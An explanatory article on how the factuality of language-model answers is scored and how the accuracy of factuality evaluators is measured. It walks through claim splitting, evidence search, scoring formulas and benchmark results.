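# Evaluating the factuality of language model outputs, and testing the evaluators

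## What factuality evaluators do and why they need testing

A factuality evaluator is a program that checks whether text from a language model, or each part of that text, is factually correct. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Their false sentences read as smoothly as their true ones. Most evaluators are also built from language models, so they make mistakes too. Meta-evaluation measures those mistakes. Researchers run an evaluator on texts for which they already have the correct verdicts, and count how often its verdicts match.

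Suppose someone asks a model about Marie Curie and gets this answer: "Marie Curie grew up in Warsaw and moved to Paris in 1891. She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with her husband Pierre and Henri Becquerel. In 1911 she won a second Nobel Prize, in chemistry, and she died in Paris in 1934." Nearly all of this is right, but Curie died in a sanatorium at Passy, in the French Alps.

An evaluator can judge this answer in segments, which are spans of the original text (here, the three sentences), or rewrite it as claims, which are short statements of one fact each that make sense on their own, such as "Marie Curie died in 1934" and "Marie Curie died in Paris". Either way, it then looks for evidence, such as a biography or an encyclopedia page, and returns a verdict on each item. The choice of unit affects the result. The last sentence contains three claims, two of them true, so an evaluator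 working by segments finds one segment in three wrong, while one working by claims finds one claim in seven wrong.

### Factuality, grounding and honesty

Factuality is agreement with the facts, as far as reliable sources can establish them. In *Factuality of Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) define it as a model's ability to produce content consistent with factual information and world knowledge. They give dictionaries, Wikipedia and textbooks as examples of reliable sources. An evaluator has only the text to judge, so it needs a definition that applies to statements. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact uses such a definition in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its 2026 report on chatbots. Its scorers ask whether a response makes verifiably accurate claims, avoids hallucination and represents the evidence correctly. "Verifiably" matters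 because a claim may be true even when an evaluator has nothing to check it against.

Grounding is agreement with a supplied document, whether or not the document is true. Suppose a user asks a model to summarize an old magazine article that wrongly says Curie died in Paris. A summary that repeats the error is grounded, so an evaluator built to compare summaries with their sources should pass it. The same evaluator should flag a summary that gives the correct place, Passy, because the article doesn't support it. The word "hallucination" blurs the difference between grounding and truth, since some researchers use it for departures from a source and others for departures from fact. Wang and colleagues point out that a hallucinated passage can be accurate.

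Honesty is saying what one believes. A guide who thinks that Curie died in Paris, and tells visitors so, is honest but wrong. Developers now apply this idea to models. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's report on its AI model Claude Mythos Preview, the company treats honesty as including truthfulness (asserting only things believed to be true), calibrated uncertainty and non-deception. An evaluator that reads only the finished answer cannot test for this kind of truthfulness, because the answer does not show what the model "believed", if the word fits a model at all.

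### What people use evaluators for

One use is to warn readers. *Factuality Challenges in the Era of Large Language Models* (Augenstein, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) explains why they need the help. Chatbots keep a confident tone even where their accuracy drops, and fluent wording makes a statement seem truer, even to intelligent people who know better. Fact-checkers are also less likely to notice a chatbot's false statement than a rumor spreading on social media, because the statement appears in a private conversation among many true ones. An evaluator running alongside the chatbot could flag the claim about Paris before someone copies it into an essay. To do that, it has to identify the particular claim or segment, since an overall score for the answer would be of little use.

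Comparing models requires only their total scores. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models, gives factuality 15% of the weight in its overall Intelligence Index, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Comparisons by subject can matter more than the overall rank. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the company's factuality test, found that the top models in the test's six domains came from three laboratories. It recommends choosing a model based on the demands of the task when knowledge is important.

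Developers can also train a model to prefer answers that an evaluator scores highly. Wang and colleagues describe work from 2023 that did this with scores from automatic fact-checkers and from models' own confidence. The results were promising on biographies and medical questions, which were the subjects used in training, but the method was largely unexplored on other subjects.

### How often current models err

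Evaluators still matter because models still make factual errors. Models have improved a great deal, but how often they err depends heavily on the questions they are asked.

AA-Omniscience tests models on specific facts in areas such as law, health, business and software engineering. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so a model loses nothing by declining to answer. In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 79% of questions answered correctly and a net score of 67. It therefore answered about 12% wrongly and left about 9% unanswered or only partly answered. The best score Jackson and colleagues reported in November 2025 was 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. The only change to the question set since then has been the removal of questions that had become too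 easy, so the comparison if anything understates the progress.

The same page also lists a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. Claude Fable 5.2 has a rate of roughly 12 in 21, or more than half, although it is wrong on about one question in eight. The lowest rate is 4%, for a version of Gemini 4, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third with 8%. A model can get a low rate by declining to answer whenever it does not know, however little it knows.

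Results are worse for longer answers with sources. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) contains 950 opening questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and coding. A second language model played the user and asked two follow-up questions each time, and the tested model was told to cite sources for its factual claims. Claude Opus 4.5 with web search did best, with an average hallucination rate of 30.2%; without web search, its rate was 60.0%. Newer models have since replaced it and may well have lower rates.

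Those percentages can include true claims with the wrong citation, because outside coding Fan and colleagues counted a claim as hallucinated if the cited work did not exist as described or did not support the claim. In one example, the model cites a real paper on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, for the claim that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge. According to the paper, answers must not change over time, so the claim is both ungrounded and false. For coding, they counted whole responses, so a single invented function made the entire response a hallucination. On LongFact, an older test of long answers about well-documented topics, Fan and colleagues put the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5 models at around 1%, even without web browsing.

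### The argument for meta-evaluation

Evaluators produced all of these figures except the human-made ones. The case for testing evaluators starts from the figures' dependence on them.

(1) *There are too many claims for people to check.* Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students check a little over 120 claims from ten responses on research papers. This took about ten hours, or some five minutes a claim, because the students had to understand the papers first. The full comparison covered 17 model configurations, with up to 4,500 claims for each outside coding. At the students' pace, one person would need more than 6,000 hours to check them, or about three years of full-time work, and new models would have made the results obsolete long before then. Full Fact's staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, and the set they scored by hand contained 22 questions.

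(2) *A program therefore gives the verdicts instead of people.* In HalluHard, the verdicts came from an LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to give a verdict. This judge first searched the web and read the sources. AA-Omniscience also uses an LLM judge. Artificial Analysis (2026) switched the grading to GPT-5.6 Luna in August 2026, citing its strong agreement with human judgment as a reason.

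(3) *The program errs.* Fan and colleagues' judge matched the two students' agreed verdicts on 97.0% of decisions about whether the cited work existed as described, and on 87.9% of decisions about whether the work supported the claim. Older results were much worse. An evaluator built on GPT-4 and Google search, cited by Wang and colleagues, reached an F1 of 0.63 at spotting false claims. F1 combines the share of false claims that an evaluator catches with the share of the claims it flags that are false, and a perfect evaluator scores 1. In *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026), frontier models acting as judges reached 0.93 on a much narrower task, finding known errors in what models had written about Monperrus himself. Evaluators probably improved between the two tests, but the tests differ too much to show by how much.

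(4) *Its errors pass into every score built on it.* For example, suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, 100 of them false. An evaluator with a catch rate of 80% (the share of false claims it flags) and a pass rate of 90% (the share of true claims it accepts) would correctly flag 80 claims and wrongly flag 90. The measured error rate would be 17% instead of the real 10%, and more than half of the flags would be false alarms. A second model with only 50 false claims in 1,000 would have a measured error rate of 13.5%, so it would appear to make about a fifth fewer errors than the first model when it actually makes half as many.

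Readers therefore need to know the evaluator's error rate to interpret its scores. Without it, they can't tell whether a reported 17% reflects a true figure of 17%, 10%, or something else.

An evaluator's errors can distort the ranking of models as well as their percentages. In the example above, the better model still comes out ahead because the evaluator treats both models alike, but that isn't always the case. Fan and colleagues noticed that Claude models cite encyclopedic sources more often than GPT models do, while GPT models more often retrieve research papers. An evaluator that handles ordinary web pages well and PDF files badly would then make more mistakes about one family of models than the other, and the ranking could change even if the models' factuality did not.

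When Artificial Analysis replaced the grading models for three of its tests at once, including AA-Omniscience, most of the ranked models moved by less than a point on the Intelligence Index, and the largest gain was 2.7 points. This is somewhat reassuring, but the index averages in many other tests, which would hide larger changes in a single one. Matching a short answer to a known one is also about the easiest task an evaluator gets. We can infer little from this result about evaluators that have to judge long free text against whatever they can find on the web.

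### Who tests the test?

Meta-evaluation tests an evaluator against labels, which are verdicts recorded as correct. An obvious objection is that the labels need testing too, because people assign most of them and make mistakes, and that any test of the labels would itself need testing, without end.

The regress is not a practical problem, because an evaluator has to be fast and cheap enough to run on everything, while a test set can be small, slow and expensive to build, since it is built only once. The students in HalluHard could spend ten hours on ten responses, whereas the judge's web searches for ten responses cost about 11 cents, plus the cost of running the model. Monperrus went further and chose his own life as the subject, because he knew it better than anyone else. That method couldn't be used to grade chatbots in general, but it can show whether a judge notices an error. The labels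 don't have to be perfect, only clearly better than the evaluator's verdicts, and extra time and expertise can usually make them so.

Because the test used only about 120 claims, chance alone could shift the judge's 87.9% by about six points in either direction. SAFE, an earlier evaluator that Fan and colleagues ran for comparison, agreed with the students on 81.8%, a difference of about seven claims. The students had agreed with each other on 92.5% before they settled on common verdicts, so the test can hardly measure performance above that level. All the claims came from questions about research papers, but the same judge also graded answers on law and medicine. The test doesn't show whether its accuracy was higher or lower there.

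Chen and colleagues (2023) tested evaluators in five domains in *FELM*, and described the assessment of factuality as "emerging yet crucial" and the testing of evaluators as under-explored. The field has since become more established. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues describe a public ranking that the company Vectara has run since 2023, based on the verdicts of its own detection model, and say that limits in current detection prompted their newer work. Stanford HAI's yearly survey of AI, the *AI Index Report 2026*, covers both Vectara's ranking and AA-Omniscience in its section on factuality.

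## How an evaluator turns an answer into a factuality score

Evaluators of long answers mostly follow the same steps. They split the answer into claims, rewrite each claim to stand alone, drop any that can't be checked, look for evidence, give a verdict on each remaining claim, and combine the verdicts into a score. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) established much of this pattern. Later evaluators, such as SAFE and VeriScore (both 2024), changed individual steps.

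Suppose a user asks a model about Clara Holm, a fictional engineer, and gets this answer: "Clara Holm was a Danish engineer, born in Aarhus in 1902. She designed the Vester Bridge, which was the longest in Denmark until 1935. In 1941 she won the city's engineering medal and moved to Oslo. Her bridges are among the most graceful of the century." Every checkable claim in the answer is true except the move to Oslo, since Holm moved to Stockholm. A careful evaluator might produce the following verdicts.

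| Claim | In fact | Evidence found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clara Holm was Danish | true | biography | supported |
| 2. Clara Holm was an engineer | true | biography | supported |
| 3. Clara Holm was born in Aarhus | true | biography | supported |
| 4. Clara Holm was born in 1902 | true | biography | supported |
| 5. Clara Holm designed the Vester Bridge | true | page on the bridge | supported |
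| 6. The Vester Bridge was the longest bridge in Denmark until 1935 | true | page on the bridge | supported |
| 7. Clara Holm won Aarhus's engineering medal in 1941 | true | none | not supported |
| 8. Clara Holm moved to Oslo in 1941 | false | biography (Stockholm) | not supported |
| Her bridges are among the most graceful of the century | opinion | – | dropped |

The score is six out of eight, or 75%, which is lower than the true share of seven out of eight, or 87.5%, because the evidence for the medal is missing.

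### Splitting, rewriting and dropping

Splitting can lose a qualifier. If the evaluator shortens claim 6 to "The Vester Bridge was the longest bridge in Denmark", a search will find longer bridges built since, and the verifier may reject the claim even though the original statement was true. The score then falls to 62.5%.

Some lost qualifiers are harder to spot because the claim still looks complete without them. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) give the example of a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles, in which John Smith's support for government regulation clashes with the host's views. If the extracted claim is only "John Smith supports government regulations", an evaluator might find evidence that Smith opposes regulation of AI or healthcare and call the claim false. To measure how often context matters, they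 searched for evidence on each claim and on a version with as much context as possible, then compared the verdicts. With Google Search, the two verdicts differed for 11.5% to 13% of claims, depending on the extraction method.

Extraction methods also differ in how many claims they produce. Metropolitansky and Larson ran two methods on the same chatbot answers, using the same language model. VeriScore's method produced about 7,400 claims, and DnD produced about 27,700. VeriScore's claims covered only 56% of the checkable details. About 11% of DnD's claims did not follow from the text, so an evaluator using them could lower a model's score for claims its answer didn't make.

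Rewriting fails when it leaves a pronoun unresolved. A search for "She moved to Oslo in 1941" may find a different woman who did, leading the evaluator to accept the false claim. The score would then rise to seven out of eight, which matches the true share, even though the evaluator has made two errors by rejecting the true claim about the medal and accepting the false one about Oslo. FActScore's extraction step did leave pronouns in place. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) quotes the extracted claim "His notable film credits include The Game."

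Even a full name may not be enough to identify the person a claim is about. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer. The claim that Ann Jansson won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships can look true because of evidence about a namesake. Adding "the Swedish footballer" prevents the mix-up. But if the claim also includes her birth date and club, few documents about her will confirm all of it, and the verifier may reject the claim over a detail that nobody asked about. In a controlled test of two rewriting methods, Gunjal and Durrett estimated that such additions could cause problems for an average of 6% of claims.

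The evaluator should then drop opinions, advice and fiction. If it keeps the sentence about graceful bridges and finds no support for it, Holm's answer scores six out of nine, or 67%. Song and colleagues report that SAFE extracted "I am 1000% better" and "My grandpa assembled a TV" as claims. They also report that its relevance check, which should remove material not worth checking, removed some material that could be checked.

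### Evidence and verdicts

The medal in claim 7 illustrates a common failure. If only a printed newspaper reported it, no web search will find it. Song and colleagues found a real case in the claim that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era. No search result mentioned the two together, and even after searching extensively themselves, they couldn't determine whether the claim was true.

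More searching does not always help. SAFE runs five Google queries per claim and reads the snippets, the short extracts that Google shows under each link. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) describes a case in which repetitive and misleading snippets led SAFE to accept the false claim that the film *City of God* had 50 Academy Award nominations. An evaluator that made a single query and processed the top five results more carefully judged the claim correctly.

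The verifier can also misread good evidence. For example, it might accept claim 8 based only on a page stating that Holm's firm opened an Oslo office in 1941.

Many evaluators, including VeriScore, give the same "unsupported" verdict to claims that the evidence contradicts and claims for which it is inconclusive. Song and colleagues had three annotators judge 320 claims against search results. The annotators found 55% supported, 3% contradicted and 42% inconclusive. On these figures, the evidence contradicted only about one in sixteen of the claims in the last two groups. A low factuality score may therefore reflect inconclusive search results as much as false statements.

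### From verdicts to a score

The usual score is factual precision:

factual precision = supported claims ÷ all claims checked

Every claim counts equally, so trivial claims can raise the average. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Core* that a biography repeating "Biden is a human" ten times would score 100%. They found that models trained to write obvious or repetitive text could easily exceed 80% without conveying substantial knowledge. Splitting an answer into claims can also raise the average, even without such training. SAFE extracted four overlapping claims from one sentence about Longwood House, beginning with "Longwood House is a place".

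Jiang and colleagues proposed a filter between splitting and verification. It removes claims that follow from one another and gives more weight to those that would be hard to guess from generic statements such as "this person exists".

Precision also rewards saying very little. "Clara Holm was a Danish engineer" contains two supported claims and scores 100%, well above the fuller answer. A recall term corrects for this by measuring how much an answer provides. FActScore has none, and Min and colleagues advised reporting the number of facts per answer and the share of questions declined alongside it. SAFE introduced a combined measure, F1@K, which VeriScore adopted. If S is the number of supported claims, N the number of claims checked, and K the number of supported claims that counts as a full answer, then:

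P = S ÷ N

R = S ÷ K, or 1 if S is larger than K

F1@K = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R), or 0 if no claim is supported

With K set to 12, three possible answers about Holm would score as follows.

| Answer | Supported / checked | Precision | Recall | F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four sentences | 6 / 8 | 75% | 50% | 0.60 |
| "Clara Holm was a Danish engineer" | 2 / 2 | 100% | 17% | 0.29 |
| The four sentences plus 12 trivial claims | 18 / 20 | 90% | 100% | 0.95 |

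The recall term correctly ranks the fuller answer above the short one. But padding raises the score even more than before, because trivial claims now increase recall as well as precision.

F1@K also measures recall only roughly, since it counts facts regardless of their importance. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen, an omission that F1@K would not detect.

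The score also depends on K, which Song and colleagues set to the median number of claims per answer in each domain (26 for biographies and 11 for ordinary chatbot conversations). A model's score therefore depends partly on how much other models write. They acknowledge that the measure favors long answers. One version of GPT-3.5 averaged 43.5 out of 100, while an earlier version averaged 56.0. They attribute the gap to the newer version's answers being about half as long.

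### Evaluators that split and search

FActScore checks biographies against Wikipedia. To test it, Min and colleagues first paid freelancers to label the facts in biographies that three systems had written of 183 people. Where two freelancers labeled the same text, they agreed on 88% to 96% of facts. Their labels gave scores of 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which could search the web.

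The automatic version replaces the freelancers with a language model that reads retrieved Wikipedia passages and answers "True" or "False". Min and colleagues reported an error rate below 2%, where error means the gap between the automatic score and the human score for a whole system. The table gives that gap, in percentage points, for their two recommended variants and for random verdicts.

| Source of the verdicts | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
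|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B with retrieval and a second, statistical check | 1.4 | 0.4 | 9.9 |
| ChatGPT with retrieval | 5.1 | 6.8 | 0.8 |
| Random | 7.5 | 8.3 | 21.5 |

No single variant tested kept its error below 2 points for all three systems, so reaching the headline figure requires choosing the right variant for each one. Random verdicts came within 8.3 points for two systems because those systems' true scores were near 50%. The measure compares totals, so wrong verdicts in opposite directions cancel out, as the medal and Oslo did in Holm's case. ChatGPT judged individual facts better than LLaMA did, but most of its mistakes were in the same direction, accepting unsupported facts. Both recommended variants ranked the three systems correctly, which random verdicts could not do. These results are from 2023 and used verifiers far weaker than today's.

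SAFE replaced Wikipedia with Google Search and added a step that rewrites claims to stand alone. Its developers, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024), found that its verdicts matched the freelancers' labels from FActScore on 72% of about 16,000 facts. They then investigated a random 100 of the disagreements themselves and judged SAFE correct in 76. Their claim that SAFE outperforms human annotators rests on those 100 cases.

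Chance could move the 76 by about eight in either direction, which would still leave SAFE well ahead. A greater weakness is that the freelancers had to check facts against Wikipedia while SAFE could search the whole web, so some of their "errors" may only mean that Wikipedia lacked the information. All the facts also came from biographies. The result shows that in 2024 a search-based evaluator could beat moderately paid workers with a narrower source, but it provides little evidence about how such an evaluator compares with experts or performs on harder subjects.

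VeriScore tries to extract only checkable claims, and it reads the surrounding sentences to resolve pronouns. Song and colleagues had three raters compare lists of claims that VeriScore and SAFE extracted from texts that were not limited to biographies. The raters preferred VeriScore's lists in 93% of 360 judgments. The best small model the team trained to give verdicts reached an F1 of 0.84 against human annotators. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore, with GPT-5 as the underlying model. GPT-5 is probably an improvement, but the human checks from 2024 did not test this version.

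VERIFY adds a third verdict, "undecidable", for when the evidence is inconclusive, perhaps because a unit of the answer is ambiguous or lacks context. Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FactBench*, built it to find prompts from real chatbot conversations that often lead to factual errors. It divides an answer into units such as facts, claims, instructions and disclaimers, and checks only the facts and claims. It then searches for evidence in up to five rounds, using the results of each round to refine the next query.

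To choose prompts for FactBench, their set of 1,000, they used a separate hallucination score:

hallucination score = (unsupported units + ½ × undecidable units) ÷ √(units checked)

An undecidable unit counts half as much as an unsupported one. The square root keeps many correct statements from masking the errors in a long answer.

For the human check, two annotators judged each of 4,467 units from 160 answers and agreed on 85.9% of the factuality labels. VERIFY's scores for whole answers tracked the annotators' scores more closely than those of three other evaluators, including FActScore and SAFE. On single units, however, Factcheck-GPT was generally more accurate. It relies on the language model's own knowledge when a search finds nothing. The annotators could choose only "factual" or "other", so the study cannot show whether people would have called the same units undecidable.

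Scores from different evaluators are not interchangeable. On FactBench's hardest prompts, GPT-4o's factual precision was 57% with FActScore, 67% with SAFE, 76% with VERIFY and 87% with Factcheck-GPT. The choice of evaluator also changed how models ranked on these prompts. VERIFY placed the larger of two Llama 3.1 models below the smaller one, while Factcheck-GPT placed it above. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues traced VERIFY's result to the larger model's frequent use of words such as "solid" and "well-known", which led to more undecidable verdicts. Factual precision counts undecidable claims as unsupported.

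### Small verifiers, plain judges and search agents

*MiniCheck* (2024) replaces only the verifier, using a small model trained to decide whether a document supports a sentence. It therefore tests grounding. Much of the model's training data is artificial. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support the fact only when read together, and then a document containing all of them. Leaving out one sentence produced a similar document that no longer supported the claim. These examples train the model to check every part of a sentence.

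MiniCheck's developers tested it on ten collections with human labels. The best version reached a balanced accuracy of 74.7%, against 75.3% for GPT-4. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the catch rate and the pass rate, so guessing gives 50%.) Both did poorly on some collections, such as answers to experts' questions, where they scored about 59%. Checking all 13,000 or so items cost 24 cents with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4. The GPT-4 of that time is long out of date, but the difference in cost explains why small verifiers are attractive for checking every answer a chatbot gives.

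*MiniCheck* also casts doubt on the need to split sentences into facts before checking them. Splitting raised GPT-4's accuracy by 0.3 points but lowered the best MiniCheck model's by 1.4, and it took two to four times as much work. It may still help a search engine find the right documents, and it shows a reader which part of a sentence is wrong.

A bare LLM judge takes a question and an answer and labels the answer correct or incorrect, without splitting it into claims or checking it against evidence. In 2023, Min and colleagues had ChatGPT judge claims without any evidence. It rated InstructGPT's biographies as 82% supported, while people rated them as 42.5% supported.

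*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) compared judges with and without search on short answers to factual questions. The four judges were small open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Their accuracy ranged from 44% to 78% without search and from 68% to 88% with three search results, and it improved for every combination of judge, answering model and question set. One of today's leading models, judging without search, would have much more knowledge to draw on, but none of events after its training.

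A model that judges answers without search may overrate its own. In *SAGE* (2025), GPT-3.5 judged 81% of its own answers to one set of questions correct without search, and 64% with it. Comparing the answers with reference answers gave 63%.

Other judges, such as the one in AA-Omniscience, are given a reference answer and only have to compare the model's answer with it. People find this kind of marking fairly clear-cut. The annotators in *SAGE*, for example, agreed with one another at least 97% of the time. But someone has to write the reference answer in advance, which is seldom possible for the many claims in a long answer.

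Search agents open and read documents rather than relying on snippets, and they search again if something is missing. If the newspaper that reported Holm's medal had put its archive online, an agent might find the report on page 6 of a scanned issue. The HalluHard judge and DeepFact-Eval are both search agents. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) found DeepFact-Eval 27.5 points more accurate than SAFE on their own benchmark.

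### Judges that can decline

An evaluator can also abstain when its confidence is below a threshold, leaving the hard cases to people. The threshold is difficult to choose, and Badshah and colleagues set it with a statistical guarantee.

In one system, the judge first answers "True" or "False" from its own knowledge. The probabilities it assigns to the two words show how uncertain it is. A split of 99% to 1% is confident, while 55% to 45% is close to a guess. If the uncertainty is below a first threshold, the verdict stands. Otherwise, the system searches the web, and the judge tries again with the top three results. The new verdict stands if its uncertainty is below a second threshold; otherwise, the judge abstains.

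The two thresholds come from a calibration set of answers with known labels. The user chooses the highest acceptable share of wrong verdicts, for example 15%. The method then selects the thresholds that accept the most answers while keeping the error rate below that limit, with a margin for chance. Suppose one pair of thresholds accepts 200 calibration answers, and 20 of those verdicts are wrong. The observed error rate is 10%, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as about 14%. This pair would meet a 15% limit but not a 10% one.

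In the experiments, error rates stayed at or below the chosen limit in every combination of judge, answering model and question set. Keeping errors within the limit reduced coverage, the share of answers that received a verdict. When Qwen3-8B, a small open model, judged its own answers to HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, coverage was 74% at a 20% error limit, 4% at 10% and zero at 5%. On a set of real Google queries, search raised the same judge's coverage from 7% to 82% at the 20% limit.

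The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- *New answers resemble the calibration set.* A different task, answering model or judge requires a new calibration. Search results change as well. About three months later, fewer than half of the top three pages were the same, but error rates stayed within the limits.
- *The labels are right.* In the main experiments they came from another language model, which compared each answer with reference answers. The guarantee therefore limits disagreement with that model, and any mistakes it made carry over.
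- *The thresholds are fixed in advance.* The proof covers one fixed pair, but the method tries many pairs and keeps the best, which makes a lucky choice more likely. Badshah and colleagues also report a stricter variant that corrects for this.

Even when the assumptions hold, the limit applies to accepted verdicts as a group. If false answers are rare, a judge could stay within 10% overall and still miss a large share of them. The experiments used short answers, so it is unclear how well the method would work on claims taken from long ones.

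The factuality score changes when an evaluator abstains on a claim and leaves it out of the count. If the evaluator abstains only on the claim about Holm's medal, the answer scores six out of seven, or 86%, close to the true 87.5%. If it also abstains on the claim about Oslo, the score rises to 100%, because the answer's only false claim is no longer counted. Scores from an evaluator that can abstain should therefore be reported with their coverage, the share of claims it judged.

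## How an evaluator's accuracy is measured

An evaluator can make a mistake by accepting a false claim or by flagging a correct one. All the usual measures of accuracy are based on counts of these two mistakes but weigh them differently, so which evaluator scores better can depend on the measure.

Suppose an evaluator checks 1,000 claims, and the labels mark 100 of them as false. Comparing its verdicts with the labels gives four counts.

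| | Label: false | Label: correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator flags the claim | 70 | 135 | 205 |
| Evaluator accepts the claim | 30 | 765 | 795 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The measures follow from these counts, with "false" as the thing to detect.

| Measure | Definition | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | false claims flagged ÷ all false claims | 70 ÷ 100 = 70% |
| Pass rate | correct claims accepted ÷ all correct claims | 765 ÷ 900 = 85% |
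| Accuracy | right verdicts ÷ all verdicts | 835 ÷ 1,000 = 83.5% |
| Precision | false claims flagged ÷ all claims flagged | 70 ÷ 205 = 34% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × catch rate ÷ (precision + catch rate) | 0.46 |
| Macro-F1 | average of the F1 for detecting false claims and the F1 for detecting correct ones | (0.46 + 0.90) ÷ 2 = 0.68 |
| Balanced accuracy | average of catch rate and pass rate | 77.5% |

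Many papers call the catch rate "recall", "sensitivity" or the "true positive rate". If a paper treats "correct" as the thing to detect, those names refer to the pass rate instead. This choice also changes F1. The same evaluator scores 0.46 at detecting false claims and 0.90 at detecting correct ones. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), a test of eight LLM judges, reports the second kind of F1. It also gives each judge's error rates in both directions, without which a reader could mistake a high F1 for skill at finding errors.

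### Accuracy and F1 depend on how many claims are false

An evaluator that accepted every claim would be right on 900 of the 1,000. Its accuracy would be 90%, higher than the 83.5% in the example, but it would never find an error.

F1 rewards the opposite habit when false claims are common. Let p be the share of items that are false. An evaluator that flags everything has a catch rate of 1, and its precision is p, since that is the share of its flags that are right. Its F1 is therefore:

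F1 = 2 × p × 1 ÷ (p + 1) = 2p ÷ (1 + p)

An evaluator that flags every item as false gets an F1 of 0.18 if 10% of the items are false, 0.67 if half are, and 0.89 if 80% are. An F1 of 0.85 would therefore be excellent on a test set with 10% false items, but worse than flagging everything on one with 80%.

LLM-AggreFact, a public benchmark for evaluators that check grounding, combines eleven datasets. *MiniCheck* assembled the first ten, and RAGTruth was added later. Each item consists of a document, a claim and a human label for whether the document supports the claim. Most of the claims come from language models, and none contains a planted error. The evaluator has to detect unsupported claims, which may still be true.

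*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) gives its evaluator's catch and pass rates on every dataset. Two of the datasets show how much the measures can differ. The accuracy and F1 figures below are calculated from the paper's counts.

| | FactCheck-GPT | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 1,190 of 1,566 (76%) | 1,269 of 16,371 (8%) |
| Catch rate | 88.9% | 90.8% |
| Pass rate | 72.9% | 84.9% |
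| Accuracy | 85% | 85% |
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| F1 from flagging everything | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Balanced accuracy | 80.9% | 87.8% |

The evaluator has the same accuracy on both datasets. On RAGTruth, that is seven points below the 92% it would get by accepting every claim. Its F1 is much higher on FactCheck-GPT, but only slightly above what it would get there by flagging every claim. Its catch rate and pass rate are both higher on RAGTruth, and balanced accuracy is the only one of the three measures that reflects this.

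Balanced accuracy doesn't depend on the share of false items, and an evaluator that accepts or flags everything scores 50%. The LLM-AggreFact leaderboard therefore calculates it for each dataset and averages the eleven results. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for choosing judges. In one of the paper's cases, 83 of 1,000 responses broke safety rules. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and passed 85% of the other responses, while judge B caught 57% and passed 92%. B scored higher on accuracy, F1 and macro-F1, but A scored higher on balanced accuracy, by 81% to 75%.

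They also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. In 75% of these, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the one that ranked models best, compared with 71% for macro-F1, 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. The simulated judges ranged from perfect to worse than guessing, so the margins could differ for the judges people actually choose between.

Balanced accuracy is less useful for deciding which evaluator should warn readers. An evaluator with a 90% catch rate and a 65% pass rate has the same balanced accuracy as one with a 65% catch rate and a 90% pass rate. If one claim in ten is false, 22% of the first evaluator's flags are correct, compared with 42% of the second's. Publishing both rates avoids this problem, because readers can combine them with the share of false claims to calculate all the other measures.

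### How evaluator errors distort model scores

Write s for the catch rate, t for the pass rate, and p for the true share of false claims in a model's output. The share that the evaluator flags, q, is then:

q = ps + (1 − p)(1 − t)

The first term covers false claims the evaluator catches, and the second covers correct claims it flags by mistake. As an example, we can use s = 0.70 and t = 0.85, from the table at the start, to compare two models with true error rates of 10% and 20%.

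Model A: 0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 20.5%

Model B: 0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.15 = 26%

The ten-point gap has shrunk to 5.5 points. Rearranging the formula shows why:

q = (1 − t) + p(s + t − 1)

A model that made no errors would still have a measured error rate of 15%, and each additional percentage point of true error adds only 0.55 points. The factor s + t − 1 is called Youden's J, and it equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. Collot and colleagues' main argument for balanced accuracy is that the higher it is, the less a true difference between models shrinks when measured.

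The direction of the distortion also depends on the true error rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the point at which the measured and true rates are equal, which is one third for these values of s and t. The evaluator overstates the error rate of models whose true rate is below one third and understates it for models above that.

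The ranking can change if s or t differs between models. If the pass rate fell to 0.75 for model A alone, perhaps because A paraphrases its sources more freely, its measured error rate would be 0.07 + 0.90 × 0.25 = 29.5%. Model A would then look worse than model B, although it makes half as many errors. Any pass rate below about 0.79 for model A would reverse the ranking.

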